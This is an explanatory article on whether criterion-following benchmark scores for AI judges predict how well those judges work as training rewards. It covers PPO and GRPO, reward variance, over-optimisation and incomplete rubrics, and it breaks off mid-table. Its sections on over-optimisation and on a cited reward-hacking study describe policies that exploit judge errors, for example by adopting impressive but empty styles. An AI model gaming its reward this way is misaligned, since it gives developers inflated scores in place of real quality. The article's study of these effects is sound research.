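# Do criterion-following benchmark scores predict how well a judge works as a training reward?

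## What the benchmarks measure and how a judge is used in training

Reinforcement learning is a common late stage of language model training. The model being trained, called the *policy*, writes a response to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives the response a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. For mathematics and code, an ordinary program can often score the response by comparing the answer with a known result or running a test. Most requests cannot be checked this way, so developers use a second model, called a *reward model*, whose score serves as a proxy for the response's quality. *Judge* is a broader term for any model that scores or compares responses, whether developers trained it for that job or prompted a general-purpose language model to do the grading.

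Older reward models learn a single, unstated idea of quality from people's choices between pairs of responses. Newer ones take a *criterion* as part of their input, which is a written standard that the developer can change without retraining the judge. The criterion may be a general principle ("prefer concise answers") or one item of a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for a single prompt or task. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats principles and rubrics as the same object at different levels of generality, since a rubric depends on the prompt and a principle does not. Criterion-following benchmarks measure how accurately a judge applies such standards to a fixed set of responses. Developers also want to know whether a judge with a higher score produces a better policy.

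### From a criterion to a number

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses one prompt to show how far a verdict depends on the criterion. A user types "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" and gives no interest rate. One response asks for the missing rate and calculates nothing, while the other assumes 3% and works out a figure. The first response wins under the human rubric, which has items on whether the response notices the missing information and avoids calculating from guesses. A rubric from a language model favors the second because it covers only whether the arithmetic is correct given the response's assumptions. Each verdict applies its rubric correctly, so a judge that follows criteria well should produce both.

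A rubric yields several verdicts, and a training algorithm needs one number. The usual conversion is a weighted average. If criterion *j* has weight wⱼ, and zⱼ is 1 when the response satisfies it and 0 otherwise, the score is

R = Σ wⱼzⱼ / Σ wⱼ

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The prompt is a question about how to use an SBOM, a list of the components in a piece of software, to tell whether a new install differs from the current one. The rubric has two hard criteria weighted 3 each and four soft criteria weighted 1 each, for a total of 10. GPT-4o, as judge, accepted everything except a soft criterion about clear organisation and stated limitations, so the response scored 9 out of 10. If the response had failed one hard criterion instead, it would have scored 7.

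Some judges return a probability that the response satisfies the criterion, which replaces zⱼ. Rubrics can also list pitfalls with negative weights. Xie and colleagues reword each pitfall as something to avoid and use the absolute value of its weight, so that satisfying more criteria always raises the score. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a single principle, so no averaging is needed. The judge is asked whether the response satisfies the principle, and the reward is the log-probability of "Yes" minus the log-probability of "No".

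### How the number steers the policy

The simplest way to use a judge is *best-of-n*, which doesn't change the policy's parameters. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the judge scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Errors in ranking the poor responses don't affect the result unless the judge scores one of them highest.

*Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) uses the judge's scores to update the policy's parameters. It compares the score for each response with an estimate of the policy's expected score on that prompt, which usually comes from another network trained alongside the policy. Responses that score above the estimate become more probable and the others less probable, and a clipping rule limits how far the probabilities can move in one update. Training usually also includes a penalty for drift. In the form Shan and Shao give, the algorithm maximises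 E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref), where E[r(x, y)] is the expected reward for response y to prompt x, β sets the weight of the penalty, and the KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of a reference model.

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) does not use the extra network. The policy generates several responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Four responses with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5 get values of about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, so the update makes the first response more likely and the last less likely. Adding 0.1 to all four scores would not change these values. If all four scores are equal, the policy learns nothing from that prompt, as Wang and colleagues point out.

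A judge's output format affects how easily it fits into this loop. A judge that scores responses one at a time makes four calls for a group of four. One that compares pairs may need six calls for a group of four and 45 for a group of ten. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) avoids this growth with a judge that reads the whole group and scores every response in one call.

### What the benchmarks contain

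RABench, also by Yu and colleagues, tests ranking under a stated principle. In one example of their judge's work, the principle calls for gentle teasing of the user, and the prompt is "What is the perfect strategy for stealing a Playstation?" The judge gives 1 out of 5 to a sober refusal with lawful alternatives, 2 to a reply that opens cheerfully and then lists tools, 4 to one that jokes and steers the user towards legal ways to get a console, and 5 to a playful reply that ends in a warning. Under a plain safety criterion, the refusal would rank near the top. The judge also ranks the replies, and it puts the refusal above the list of tools, which contradicts its scores. This would matter if a benchmark graded the ranking and a training run used the scores.

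To build the benchmark, Yu and colleagues wrote 200 principles about the content, structure, style, tone or logic of a response and set 50 of them aside for testing. They took prompts from RewardBench, an earlier general benchmark for reward models, and discarded its responses and labels. Ten language models then wrote new responses, each told to try to follow the principle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored and ranked these responses, and an algorithm searched for the longest ordering supported by at least a set number of the four models (three, for instance). Two people checked each consensus ranking, which was kept only if both found it valid. They agreed 89% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57, which is moderate agreement after correcting for chance. The benchmark contains 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs.

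Language models wrote these labels, and people vetted them. The published algorithm appends any response outside the agreed ordering to the end of the list, in the order that one model gave, so the lower part of a ranking can rest on less agreement than the upper part. GPT-4.1 helped to produce the labels, so its pairwise accuracy of 82.5%, the highest on the benchmark, presumably includes some agreement with itself.

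All the labels in PrincipleBench come from people. Wang and colleagues obtained unreleased annotations from an existing dataset, in which three people had marked each response for seven faults, including incorrect information, repetition and the wrong language. They reworded the faults as principles ("accuracy of facts", "avoidance of repetition") and kept only the labels on which all three annotators agreed. Each of the 487 samples pairs a response that satisfies a principle with one that does not. A judge that compares the two side by side must choose correctly in both orders of presentation, so random guessing scores 25% rather than 50%.

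PrincipleBench's labels are cleaner than RABench's, but nearly every reader would endorse its principles. A conventional reward model that isn't given the principle scores 89.5% on PrincipleBench, against 91.6% for the best principle-following judge that Wang and colleagues tested. In most of these pairs, the response that satisfies the principle also seems to be the better response overall, so a judge can do well by preferring generally good answers. This works less well on RABench, where Yu and colleagues report between 63% and 71% for three conventional reward models and 81.9% for their own judge.

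RubricBench supplies a rubric with each pair of responses. Zhang and colleagues selected 1,147 difficult pairs from existing preference benchmarks. They favoured prompts with several requirements, some of them unstated, and pairs in which the worse response looks better, for example because it is at least 1.5 times as long or has neater formatting. They also sought out cases where the conclusion looks sound but the reasoning is faulty. Annotators then wrote two to ten yes/no items for each prompt without seeing the responses, so they could not tailor the rubric to the preferred answer. Two annotators worked independently, and a senior reviewer merged their versions.

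The labels in RubricBench record which response people preferred, not which rubric items each response satisfies. A judge can therefore fail by misapplying a good rubric or by applying a bad one correctly. To separate these failures, Zhang and colleagues ran the same models under three conditions. DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 38.8% with no rubric, 57.8% with a rubric it wrote itself, and 84.9% with the human rubric. Only the last score tests how well the model follows criteria it is given. The first is below the 50% expected from guessing and the second is only modestly above it, partly because the pairs were chosen to have misleading surface features.

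Xie and colleagues labelled each response on each criterion separately. Their PointRubric set has 1,042 questions, with four responses and six criteria per question, and GPT-4o gave a yes or no for every combination of response and criterion, producing 25,008 labels. A human annotator reviewed 600 of these decisions without seeing GPT-4o's answers and agreed with it on 90.9% of them by weight. Most of the disagreements concerned soft qualities like completeness and clarity. This format is the closest of the four to rubric-based training because the judge's verdicts add up to a reward in the way described above. A companion set, RaR-Science-Static, has the same kind of labels for 1,500 science questions, with two responses per question and rubrics of six to eleven criteria.

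The responses in PointRubric are less like those in training. Xie and colleagues had models write one answer to satisfy every criterion, one to sound authoritative while missing the point, one to follow about half of the rubric, and one without seeing the rubric. They then dropped questions for which the scores did not spread out as planned. The average scores, in that order, are 10.0, 0.9, 6.4 and 8.5 out of 10. Four samples from one policy on one prompt will usually be much closer in score, so they are harder to tell apart.

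### Static accuracy and the two training outcomes

*Static accuracy* is a judge's agreement with the labels on a fixed set of responses, measured before the judge is used in training. For pairs, it is the share in which the judge's choice matches the label. For yes/no labels, it is the share of correct verdicts, though benchmarks differ in the details. PointRubric, for example, counts an error on a hard criterion three times as heavily as one on a soft criterion. A score of 85% therefore means different things on different benchmarks, and scores are mainly useful for comparing judges on the same benchmark.

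The *training outcome* is the quality of the policy after training on the judge's reward, as measured by something other than that judge. The judge's own reward can't be the measure because training raises it whether or not the responses improve. *Predictive validity* is how well static accuracy forecasts the training outcome across judges. Suppose a team trains the same policy ten times with the same prompts and settings, changing only the judge. The benchmark has high predictive validity if ranking the judges by static accuracy gives roughly the same order as ranking their policies by quality. One successful run with an accurate judge is weak evidence of high predictive validity, because a less accurate judge might have done as well.

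"Quality" in that definition can mean that the policy satisfies the stated criterion more often or that it is better in general, and discussions of reward models often conflate the two. Xie and colleagues mainly measured whether the policy satisfied the criteria. After training, GPT-4o scored its responses to new science questions against the rubrics for those questions. Wang and colleagues measured general quality. Their judge scored each response by a principle that was attached to the prompt but hidden from the policy, but they evaluated the finished policy on MT-Bench, WildBench and Arena Hard v2, where another language model grades overall quality. Yu and colleagues measured both after training on a single safety principle. They counted refusals on safe and unsafe prompts and compared text quality separately.

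A policy can improve on one of these outcomes without improving on the other. One principle that Yu and colleagues wrote to probe their judge is "I want only long responses; accuracy and other factors should be completely ignored." A perfectly accurate judge of that principle would train a policy that satisfies it but is worse for almost any purpose. A judge that partly ignores the principle and rewards good writing might improve the policy in general without making it satisfy the principle any better.

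Predicting a policy's general quality, unlike predicting whether it satisfies the criteria, therefore requires assuming that the criteria capture what makes a response good. If a judge with high static accuracy produces a policy that does worse than expected on general measures, the judge may have failed when used in training, or it may have correctly applied a poor criterion. Benchmarks that supply the criterion cannot distinguish these cases because they don't test whether the criterion is good.

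### Why developers choose by benchmark

The compute required makes it hard to choose a judge the obvious way, by training a policy with each candidate and keeping the best. Wang and colleagues report that training their 32-billion-parameter policy took 864 node-hours on nodes of eight H100 GPUs. At that rate, testing ten candidate judges would take 8,640 node-hours. Their fast judge takes less than a tenth of a second per benchmark task, so it would finish PrincipleBench in under a minute. A judge that reasons before answering takes more than ten seconds per task, or about an hour and a half for the whole set if the tasks run one after another.

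A research group can compare a handful of judges directly by using each one in a small training run. Xie and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on 1,600 prompts, and a run took about nine hours with a light judge and eleven with a heavier one. That is still hundreds of times as long as running a fast judge on a benchmark, and the ranking of judges at that scale may not hold for a larger policy or another domain.

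Researchers therefore often choose a judge by its benchmark score. For their main training run, Wang and colleagues picked the judge with the best results on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which mostly test whether a judge can recognise a correct answer. That judge scored 83.8% on PrincipleBench, while their faster one scored 91.6%. They explain that RM-Bench and JudgeBench are the better predictors because the general benchmarks they used to evaluate the finished policy also mainly test correctness. Yu and colleagues chose a Skywork reward model as the conventional baseline in their own training comparison because it led on the safety portion of RM-Bench.

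## Theory: why an accurate judge can be a poor source of reward

Choosing a judge by its benchmark score makes sense if static accuracy and the training outcome rise together. They are averages of different quantities, though. On a benchmark of pairs, the static accuracy of a judge J is

A(J) = the share of stored pairs (y, y′) that J puts in the labelled order

and the training outcome is

Q(J) = E[q(x, y)], where y is a response to prompt x from the policy π_J

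Here q is true quality and π_J is the policy trained on J's scores. A(J) depends only on which of two stored responses scores higher. Q(J) also depends on how far apart the scores are, which responses training makes more common, whether J scores those responses correctly, and whether the labels reflect q. A judge with a high A(J) can fail on any of these.

### Scores that are too close together

Suppose a policy writes four responses to one prompt, with true qualities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A judge that scores all four 1.0 supplies no signal under GRPO. Another judge scores them 0.3, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9. It misorders one of the six pairs, yet GRPO turns its scores into *advantages* (the normalised values that weight the update) of about −1.27, 0.12, −0.35 and 1.50. The update makes the worst response less likely and the best more likely, and misordering the middle two does little harm.

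The judge that gave 1.0 to everything could still have high static accuracy, because stored responses often differ a lot in quality. A lenient judge may separate a complete answer from an empty one while giving full marks to every competent answer. Matched training runs show how often rubric judges do this in practice. The resulting ties are also hard to repair afterwards. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) considers adding artificial responses with a score of 0 to a group in which every real response scored 1. The real responses all get the same positive advantage, so the policy still cannot learn which of them is best.

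Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that scores can slow training without being exactly equal. They measure within-group spread by the *reward variance*, which is the variance of the judge's scores over the responses that the policy would write to a prompt. Let V be the average reward variance over the training prompts before training starts. Their first theorem concerns t, the training time needed to raise the expected reward on a prompt by a chosen amount:

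t ≥ C · V^(−1/3)

Dividing V by 1,000 therefore multiplies the minimum time by ten. The bound applies to gains in true quality as well as in the judge's own reward. The constant C depends on the size of the desired gain, the maximum response length, the weight of the KL penalty, and how much the network's outputs change when its parameters change.

The result follows from the form of the gradient. Leaving aside the KL penalty, the gradient is an average over responses. Each response contributes the direction that would make it more likely, multiplied by its score minus the average score. If all the likely responses score close to the average, their contributions are close to zero, and so is the gradient. Razin and colleagues also showed that the higher-order derivatives shrink along with the variance of the scores, so the gradient can't grow quickly and speed up training after a slow start.

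The proof assumes that rewards lie between −1 and 1, that the policy, like a language model, chooses tokens through a softmax, and that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. Real training estimates the gradient from a few samples.

Multiplying all of a judge's scores by 0.001 shrinks V but keeps the scores in the same order, so even a perfectly accurate judge can have a V close to zero. The second theorem uses this fact for a *tabular* policy, a simplified model with a separate adjustable parameter for every possible response. For any such starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate judge whose scores are so close together that true quality takes arbitrarily long to rise. There is also a judge that gets almost every pair wrong but makes true quality rise fast. It gives 1 to a single good response and low scores, in the wrong order, to all the others, so its accuracy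 is at most 2/N, where N is the number of possible responses.

The proof shows that such judges exist, but not how common they are. Its full version shows that a slow judge and a fast one exist at almost any two levels of accuracy, so it doesn't imply that inaccurate judges are better. The proof also concerns early training, and Razin and colleagues point out that a less accurate judge is more likely to train the policy in the wrong direction if training goes on for long.

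A third theorem shows that the best judge depends on the policy being trained. Suppose one judge gives a high score to good response A and the same low score to everything else, while a second judge does the same for good response B. A policy that already writes A fairly often and almost never writes B learns quickly from the first judge and arbitrarily slowly from the second. The reverse holds for a policy with the opposite habits. Razin and colleagues gave both policies the same average quality, so a better starting policy doesn't explain the difference. A benchmark's single ranking of judges can therefore be right for one of these policies and wrong for the other.

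None of this applies to best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate judge is always optimal for best-of-n, however close together its scores are.

#### The experiments

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues treated ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the true reward. They used it to relabel UltraFeedback, a public set of prompts and responses, and trained five reward models on different mixtures of stored pairs and pairs written by the policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The sixth judge was ArmoRM itself, with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the prompts. They put all the judges on a common scale and measured the following values.

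| Judge | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on stored responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, compressed on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

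The policy was trained on each judge with RLOO, which compares each response's score with the scores of the other samples but does not divide by the standard deviation. The compressed judge raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate judges. Even the unmodified true reward did worse than one of the learned reward models in the first couple of epochs. In longer runs, the learned reward models lost this advantage because true quality under them levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

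After one epoch, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in true quality was 0.83 across the six judges. Accuracy's correlation with that gain was −0.28 when measured on the policy's own responses and −0.51 on stored responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Six judges is a small sample, and one was included because it was accurate and slow, which lowers the correlations for accuracy. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship changes with the choice of judges.

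The results for variance were also weaker in four further experiments with a 1-billion-parameter policy. Variance had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.41 with the gain in true quality, but still 0.66 to 0.94 with the gain in the judge's own reward. It seems to be a good predictor of how fast the judge's score will rise and a much poorer predictor of whether the responses will improve.

Razin and colleagues also found this dependence on the policy when they trained several policies on four public reward models, which had not been built to show it. The models' scores on RewardBench, the general benchmark, ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. RM-Tulu-V2-8B, which scored 74.5, gave the largest gain in true reward (0.320) for their own fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B. For the instruction-tuned version of the same model, it gave the smallest gain (0.097), and the judge with the top RewardBench score gave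 the largest (0.124). Training on RM-Gemma-2B, the judge with the most spread, raised that judge's own reward more than training on any other judge raised theirs, but RM-Gemma-2B was too inaccurate for true quality to rise with it.

#### What GRPO changes

The theorem describes the gradient of the plain reward objective, but rubric-based training often uses GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation. If a judge gave the four responses above scores of 0.997, 0.998, 0.999 and 1.000, their advantages would be −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as if the scores were their true qualities. GRPO therefore corrects for the compressed judge of the second theorem when scores are noise-free. It doesn't help with the slow judge of the third, which gives identical scores to nearly everything the policy writes, so most groups have no spread to rescale.

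Real scores contain noise, and GRPO enlarges that too, so tiny differences can produce full-size updates that are noisy. If errors of up to 0.003 turned the same scores into 0.999, 0.998, 1.000 and 0.997, the worst response would get an advantage of 0.45 and the best −1.34. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives a similar example for scores that move in fixed steps, as rubric scores do. If one response in a group of eight scores a single step above the other seven, it gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, whatever the size of the step. One doubtful verdict on a minor criterion can therefore move the policy as much as the difference between a perfect response and seven failures.

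*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the error in GRPO's estimated gradient for a prompt has a lower bound inversely proportional to the reward variance. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) adds some experimental support. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards improved results when rewards were finely graded and noisy, and had little effect in mathematics, where the reward was exactly 0 or 1. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares GRPO with Dr. GRPO, a variant to which the theorem applies more directly because it omits the division.

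Razin and colleagues repeated the comparison of public judges with GRPO and again found no single best judge, but these runs are a poor test of whether reward variance matters. They sampled two responses per prompt, and *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the reward difference. If Razin and colleagues normalised in the standard way, a small difference had the same effect as a large one. Neither accuracy nor variance explains why one policy gained 0.131 from GRM-Gemma-2-2B and only 0.067 from GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, since the two judges were equally accurate on its responses (70.0%) and the second had higher variance.

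For GRPO, the useful measures are therefore the spread of a judge's scores within a group relative to their noise, and the share of groups in which all scores are equal. A criterion-following benchmark that reports only accuracy doesn't measure either. A developer can measure both easily and without labels by sampling several responses per prompt, scoring them twice, and comparing the differences between responses with the differences between the two passes. The responses have to come from the policy that the developer intends to train, so a fixed benchmark can't supply them.

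### Errors among the highest-scoring responses

Accuracy on random pairs counts every mistake equally. Suppose that 5% of a policy's responses are bad, but the judge scores them above all the others and orders every other pair correctly. It misorders only pairs with exactly one bad response, which make up 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of pairs, so its accuracy is about 90%. Best-of-16 picks a bad response whenever at least one of the sixteen samples is bad, which happens 1 − 0.95^16 = 56% of the time. With 64 samples it happens 96% of the time, so generating more responses makes the result worse.

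A second judge might reverse the order of the worst 31% of responses but rank everything else correctly. It would score about 90% on a benchmark of random pairs, like the first judge. Its errors would affect best-of-16 only if all sixteen samples came from the worst 31%, which happens on fewer than one in a hundred million prompts.

Reinforcement learning concentrates on high scores in a similar way. If training reaches the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, each response's original probability is multiplied by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is its score and β the weight of the penalty. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, used this to work out how the location of a judge's errors affects the result. They assume that true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the starting policy and that the judge's scores are a rearrangement of the true ones,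 with f(q) the score for quality q. Expected quality after training is then

∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)]

where u is the judge's score and f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of responses with that score. At β = 0.1, a response with the top score counts about 148 times as much as one with a middling score. In the example above, the bad 5% would grow to 39% of the policy's output at β = 0.1 and 63% at β = 0.05.

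When Zhang and colleagues reversed the judge's ranking of the best responses, the policy's win rate looked acceptable while the policy stayed close to its starting point, then collapsed as it moved further away. A judge that ranked only the top 10% of responses correctly came close to the best possible result once the policy had moved a moderate distance. Their theoretical model gives all responses of equal quality the same score, whereas a real judge may overrate only those with a certain style.

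Two responses that satisfy every item in a rubric get the same score, even if one is much better. In the same work, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare pairs of responses and add criteria that told them apart, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO on the refined rubrics. On one set of general prompts, the win rate against a stronger model was 31.3% with the original rubrics. It rose to 33.5% after refinement on a pair of good responses, 36.8% after refinement on a pair from a better model, and 39.7% after refinement on four varied pairs of very good responses. This fits the theory, but GPT-4.1 also chose the winners, so the results show improvement by the standards of the model that wrote the rubrics.

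*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained smaller reward models on its labels to act as judges. It plotted true reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The curves followed d(a − b·d) for best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning, with a and b fitted to the data. In both cases, true reward rose and later fell while the judge's reward kept rising, which is called over-optimisation. In best-of-n, larger judges had smaller values of b, so true reward declined more gently.

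Gao and colleagues also showed that some errors cannot cause the decline. If a judge's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then selecting for high scores partly selects for noise, but true quality still rises whenever the score does. Quality falls only if the judge makes other kinds of errors, such as consistently preferring something bad. Two judges with the same accuracy can differ in which kinds of errors they make.

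*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) relates how much optimisation is useful to how much preference data was used to train the judge. In its model, the gain in true reward is at most proportional to √min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}. K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of preference comparisons used to train the judge, and p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes roughly log(pM), increasing it further does not raise this limit. A law of this form fitted the paper's experiments with R² between 97% and 99%. It is less clear what M would be for a general-purpose language model that reads a rubric.

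#### Errors that do no harm

Some mistakes that lower a judge's accuracy make no difference to training, and a few help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified policy with exact gradients and a single prompt. If the judge gives a response a wrong score that is below the policy's current average, the response generally doesn't gain probability, so the error is harmless. Errors are also harmless on responses that the policy writes rarely enough, but the rarity required grows exponentially with the length of training.

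The helpful errors involve mediocre responses. In one simulation, the best response has a true reward of 1, a more common one has 0.8, and all the others have −1. A policy trained on the true reward first concentrates on the 0.8 response and stalls there. If the judge wrongly scores that response −1, the policy moves straight to the best one. The delay under the true reward can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start.

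This matters for rubrics because a weighted average gives partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO on prompts with two added constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, while the other gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise. When the policy already satisfied one constraint far more often than the other, partial credit could teach it only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. In some cases with a similar imbalance, however, partial credit worked and all-or-nothing failed. In these runs, training could stall even if every verdict was correct.

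Shang and colleagues used the analysis to define a "harm-aware" accuracy, which ignores a misordered pair if the worse response scores below the policy's average. Across 13 reward models, this measure usually predicted the training outcome better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

A criterion-following benchmark could detect errors among the responses a judge scores highest if it reported them separately. For rankings, it could record how often the judge's first choice is a poor response. For yes/no labels, it could record false acceptances among responses the judge gives full marks. Rare errors are harder to detect. PointRubric contains 4,168 responses, so a flaw that affects one in a thousand would appear about four times, if at all, and would hardly change the score. Best-of-n with a large n, or a long training run, would find it much more often.

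### Stored responses and the policy's own

The table above shows that a judge's accuracy depends heavily on whose responses it scores. Among the five learned reward models, the one trained only on stored pairs was the most accurate on stored responses (76.2%) and the least accurate on the policy's (58.7%). The one trained only on the policy's pairs showed the reverse. Across all five, the two accuracy rankings are almost exact opposites. Razin and colleagues found that judges with high accuracy on stored responses and low accuracy on the policy's own worked poorly as training rewards and tended to cause a decline in true quality.

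They had produced this reversal deliberately by varying the training data. The accuracy ranking of their four public reward models was the same on responses from the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B policy as on stored responses, apart from a tie at the top. But all four were less accurate there, scoring 67.6% to 73.7% instead of 80.0% to 86.0%, as one would expect when every response comes from the same policy. For off-the-shelf judges, then, stored responses may give a usable ranking at the start of training even when the accuracy figure is too high.

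Training adds to the shift introduced by the starting policy, because it moves the policy towards whatever the judge scores highly, including responses it overrates. Suppose 0.5% of a benchmark's stored responses use an impressive but empty style that the judge overrates. If the judge grades responses one at a time, getting all of these wrong lowers its benchmark accuracy by half a percentage point. If training then makes the style 100 times as common, half of the policy's responses will use it, and the same judge's accuracy on the policy's responses may drop by about 50 points.

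Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in their curves to this sort of shift, and give length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the judge's training data, the judge may learn to prefer longer answers without limit. That rule works until the policy writes answers longer than any in the data.

Shang and colleagues report a result that counts against shift as a general explanation. They weighted the benchmark pairs by how likely the policy was to write the responses in them, which should help if improbable responses were distorting the measurement, but the weighting did not consistently improve the forecast. However, reweighting can only adjust the balance among responses already in the set. It cannot add responses the policy will produce later.

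A fixed benchmark has the same limitation. Its designers can include some exploits they anticipate, such as the authoritative but empty answers in PointRubric, and responses from many models, as in RABench. These test the judge against mistakes that somebody has thought of or that existing models already make. To find other mistakes, someone has to sample new responses from the policy as it trains and score them with a reference judge.

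### Criteria that leave something out

The cases so far assume that the labels describe quality correctly and that the fault lies with the judge or the training method. The reward can also be poor because the criterion omits something that matters, even if the judge applies it perfectly. Such a judge has 100% static accuracy by definition, both on stored responses and on the policy's own, and spread need not be a problem.

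Leaving a quality out of the rubric does little harm if that quality improves along with the listed ones, but it becomes a problem when they compete. Suppose a response has limited space and devotes a share s of it to the rubric's items and the rest to something the rubric omits, such as explaining where the answer might be wrong. Let the judge's score be √s and true quality be √s + √(1 − s). As s rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the score rises from 0.32 to 0.71 and quality rises from 1.26 to 1.41. At s = 1, the score reaches its maximum of 1.00, but quality falls to 1.00, which is lower than it was at s = 0.1.

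True quality in this example rises and then falls, much as it does when a policy is over-optimised against a faulty judge. Gao and colleagues note that their results resemble earlier work by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who showed that a reward that ignores some relevant features can, under certain conditions, lead to unlimited losses. A developer who sees quality decline during training therefore can't tell from the shape of the curve whether to replace the judge or rewrite the rubric. A better judge helps only if the judge is at fault. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a run in which strong judges preferred the trained policy when they used the rubric, but judges of the same class preferred the original policy without it.

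PrincipleBench, RABench and PointRubric cannot detect an incomplete criterion, because their labels follow the criterion. RubricBench, whose labels follow people's preferences, can reveal some omissions. If a capable judge applies a rubric correctly and still picks the response people did not prefer, the rubric has probably left out the reason for their preference. This only works if the two responses in some of the stored pairs differ in the quality the rubric omits. For example, if both responses in every pair are honest, leaving honesty out of the rubric does not lower the judge's score.

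Incomplete criteria can even make a better judge score worse on a benchmark. For example, a rubric for a medical question might have no item on dangerous advice. If a judge lowers its marks for such advice anyway, a benchmark whose labels follow the rubric would count each deduction as an error. That judge could still be the better one to train on if the aim is a policy that gives better answers.

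## Correlations across many general reward models

Theory shows that an accurate judge can train a poor policy, but not how often this happens with real judges. To find out, researchers can score many reward models on a benchmark, use each one for selection or training, and correlate the scores with the results. The largest studies of this kind cover general reward models, which read a prompt and a response but no separate criterion. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models with best-of-n and 17 with reinforcement learning.

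Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (whether a response answers the question asked) and ties. In the first five domains, a reward model must score the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing scores 25%. The ties domain has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and mainly tests whether every right answer outscores every wrong one. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users. Malik and colleagues checked for overlap with twenty common tests of language models, so shared prompts should not inflate the correlations.

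### Choosing the best of sixteen responses

For best-of-n, Malik and colleagues used Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained on example responses but not yet on preferences. It generated 16 responses to each prompt in seven tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning, factual recall, instruction following and open-ended chat. Across the 113 reward models, the average best-of-16 result on the seven tests had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score.

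Scores in the factuality domain correlated most strongly with the results, and scores in the mathematics domain predicted results on the mathematics and coding tests particularly well. The benchmark was worse at predicting results on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and PopQA, which tests factual recall. Results on those two tests also correlated less strongly with results on the other tests, so the tests themselves account for part of the weaker prediction.

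The figure of 0.87 also depends on the policy. Malik and colleagues tried stronger policies, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but so many of their sixteen responses were already correct that the choice of reward model made less difference, and results on the seven tests stopped correlating with one another. A team choosing a judge for a strong policy should therefore expect a weaker relationship between benchmark scores and results, at least on tests the policy nearly always passes.

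*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a 2025 survey, cites lower correlations for best-of-n. The Spearman correlations range from −0.4 to 0.4 for pairwise benchmarks such as RewardBench, and from 0 to 0.7 for RMB, a benchmark that includes items with more than two responses.

### Training with PPO

Malik and colleagues then trained the same Tulu model with PPO, using 17 reward models they had built. Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on stored pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model, had raised that average to 60.3 with the same preference data. The results fall into four groups.

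| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, trained on matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, trained on flipped preferences | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
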